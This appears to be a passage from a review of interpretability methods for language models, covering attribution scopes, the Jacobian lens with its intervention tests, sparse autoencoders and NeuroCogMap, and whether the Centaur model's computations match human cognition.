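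The three Scopes differ only in v. *Semantic Scope* uses the direction that raises the logit of one chosen token. *Fisher Scope* uses the direction in which a small change to y most alters the whole set of probabilities. *Temperature Scope* uses the direction of y itself. Moving y in this direction makes it longer and multiplies every logit by the same factor. Doubling logits of 1 and 0 raises the first option's probability from 0.73 to 0.88, so this Scope measures influence on the model's confidence.

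For an experiment with two buttons, Fisher Scope seems the best choice. If nearly all the probability falls on the two answers, its direction is the one that changes the difference between their logits. This avoids the problem with single utilities, whose gradients can change even when the predictions don't.

Liu and colleagues tested the Scopes by replacing the top-ranked 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with zeros and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. A more negative score is better. On passages that require long-range context, Llama-3.2 3B scored −1.17 with Fisher Scope, −1.12 with gradient times input, −0.67 with integrated gradients and −0.23 with random removal. The Scopes are much better than random removal but only slightly better than gradient times input, the simplest older method. In one translation test with Gemma-3 4B, Temperature Scope did worse than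 both older methods. Replacing tokens with zeros also gives the model unfamiliar inputs, as blacking out part of a camera image does.

The Scopes have the same limits as other local slopes. Liu and colleagues add that the Scopes do not account for the model's internal structure, and that attention sinks can give the first tokens high scores. In a choice experiment, the opening words of the instructions might therefore look influential for reasons unrelated to the task.

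### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* starts from an inner layer instead of the input. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find which words a layer makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

At each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed table, W, to get a logit for every token. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to the list at an earlier layer. It assumes that the numbers mean the same thing at both layers, and this assumption becomes less accurate further from the output.

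The Jacobian lens first translates the earlier list into the terms of the final layer. For layer l, it uses the average Jacobian

J(l) = average of dh(final, t′) / dh(l, t)

where h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions and 1,000 texts. They then computed

lens = softmax of W × norm(J(l) × h(l))

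where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The tokens with the highest values are the lens's reading of that layer.

Averaging can hide effects that differ between texts. Suppose a layer's list has two numbers, and the texts fall into two equally common kinds. Raising the first number by 1 raises the logit for "switch" by 0.9 in one kind of text and by 0.1 in the other, an average of 0.5. Raising the second number by 1 raises the logit by 0.4 in one kind and lowers it by 0.4 in the other, an average of zero. The lens would miss the second number, although it matters in every text. Gurnee and colleagues average on purpose, to separate a general disposition to say a word from the use of that information in one context. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that the averaged direction for a word is still the one that raises its score fastest across contexts,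 to first order. In any single context, another direction may raise it faster.

### Testing the lens by intervention

Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, they told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens gave "Soccer". When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the residual stream and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

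This is partly true by construction, because the lens picks out directions that make words more likely. For a stricter test, the researchers measured the model's full representation of a concept while it prepared to talk about that concept, then split the representation into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the lens directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

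They also inserted concepts while the model read a question about whether it detected an implanted thought. Inserting "lightning" made the model report lightning only when it reached the relevant point in its answer, so the direction did more than force the word out immediately. In another test, the model copied an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens gave "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

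However, the model can use information that the lens misses. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it gave one, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. The label appeared only when they asked for the part of speech. Similarly, the model may use risk to predict the choice in a gambling task even if "risk" is missing from the lens. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

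An outside reviewer invited by Anthropic found the experiments on intermediate steps the most convincing. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model must identify France, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping France for another country in the middle layers changed the capital. This worked better in those layers than swapping Paris itself, so the France direction was probably not just a rough copy of the Paris one. The reviewer's team reproduced several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, using only 25 texts for the average. The reviewer considered the lens good for suggesting hypotheses but less suited to confirming them, and warned that suppressing a lens direction may simply stop a model from producing a word, which can change the rest of its answer.

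An independent attempt on GPT-2 failed. It measured how well each lens recovered the token the model itself would predict next. In a version with 124 million parameters, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. In a version with 355 million, it did better at one of 23 layers, by a trivial margin. More data did not help, and the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting later tokens, which it should be good at.

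These models are far smaller than the ones where the lens worked, which may plausibly explain the different results. Qwen is about 76 times the size of the larger GPT-2, and a small model may do too little intermediate reasoning for the lens to find. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. But tests on two small models are not enough to establish at what size the lens becomes useful, so anyone applying it to a new model should first check it on questions with known intermediate steps.

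*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens to describe directions inside a model by the words they make more or less likely. Applied to Centaur, the lens could show whether a word such as "switch" appears before the model predicts that a participant will change buttons. Replacing "switch" with "stay" would then test whether the prediction depends on that word.

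### Sparse autoencoders and NeuroCogMap

A *sparse autoencoder* can find concepts that have no single word. Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few *features*, chosen from many thousands:

h ≈ b + sum of a(f) × d(f) over all features f

Here b is a constant list of numbers, d(f) is the direction of feature f, and a(f) is how active the feature is. Training rewards reconstructing h accurately with few active features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most and try to name it. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* points out that this method simplifies what a model represents but not how it computes. The paper's method therefore also trains the Jacobian between input and output features to be mostly zeros, so that each output feature depends on only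 a few input features.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, use sparse autoencoders to link language models to human cognition. They recorded feature activity in Gemma2-2B on a wide range of test questions, discarded features that were rarely active or responded to almost everything, and grouped the rest into 270 "parcels" by how similarly they responded. Each parcel has a short description, such as "Contradiction Analysis". The descriptions helped predict which new texts would activate a parcel, and changing a parcel's activity tended to change the output in the way its description suggested. The number 270 is less objective than it looks, because the score used to choose it included a language model's ratings of the descriptions.

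The researchers then used parcel activity to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. The average correlation was 0.407, compared with 0.367 for the best of the other language-model measures and 0.123 for the rate of words. For ten people doing a two-step decision task, similar to one Ji-An and colleagues studied in rats and mice, the correlation was 0.355. But BERT, a much older language model, reached 0.339, so most of this correlation does not depend on the parcels.

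The same task provided the test most relevant to behavioural models. The classical formula combines two strategies: repeating whatever was rewarded, and planning with knowledge of which choice leads where. Sun and colleagues found participants whom a language model predicted better than this formula, and identified the parcels associated with the advantage. One AI agent used these clues to propose new strategies, and another turned them into code. The resulting formula added, among other things, a changing balance between the two strategies and a tendency to switch by rule. A control used the same agents and the same search effort but only the behavioural data. The AIC on new participants was:

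| Data | Classical formula | Found from behaviour alone | Found with NeuroCogMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 participants | 268.77 | 268.73 | 262.45 |
| 100 participants | 478.29 | 473.53 | 465.95 |

The control makes this good evidence that the internal clues helped the search. The new formula's improvement over the classical one is modest, at 2.4% and 2.6%, and one successful search can't show how often the clues would help. The better fit supports the new formula as a description of people's choices, wherever the idea came from, but it doesn't show that people have anything like the parcels.

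### From the model's computation to the person's

Suppose an intervention shows that Centaur tracks uncertainty and uses it to predict when someone will switch. Concluding that people also track uncertainty requires assuming that they reach their choices in a similar way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur's proponents take this kind of similarity for granted, although a system that thinks and one that does not could seem equivalent if only their outputs are compared.

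A transformer and a person can make the same choices in different ways, like the two earlier learning programs, one of which keeps a running value while the other stores every reward. The transformer is closer to the program that stores every reward, because the whole session stays in its input, whereas a person may remember only a rough value. Sun and colleagues warn of the same problem with their own labels, since a task that requires memory in people may only require a language model to look something up in its text.

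Errors can help to separate such accounts, because different computations tend to fail in different ways. A person who keeps a running value should be poor at recalling individual rewards from early in the session, while a system that can look them up may recall them well. Centaur's recall of 256 digits suggests that it is not constrained by human memory limits in memory tasks.

Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it. A separate regression using this uncertainty explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% using Llama's uncertainty. That is impressive, since Centaur was not trained on response times. But Orr and colleagues note that Centaur has no account of how long each mental process takes. The result therefore supports the claim that Centaur's uncertainty reflects how hard a choice is,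 but not that Centaur goes through the same steps as people do.

Brain data raise a similar problem. Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans from the two-step task better than Llama's did, but a regression on thousands of numbers can succeed merely because two systems contain some of the same information. A sharper test would compare brain data with two accounts that make different predictions, for example about whether activity after a reward follows the running value or the individual reward.

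New tasks offer the most direct test, particularly if people and the model receive the same written version, as Orr and colleagues suggest. Researchers could interrupt a session with a distracting task, which might blur a person's memory of a value but would leave the earlier rewards in the text the model receives. They would need to record Centaur's predictions before collecting the data, because with further training it could probably learn to match either result.
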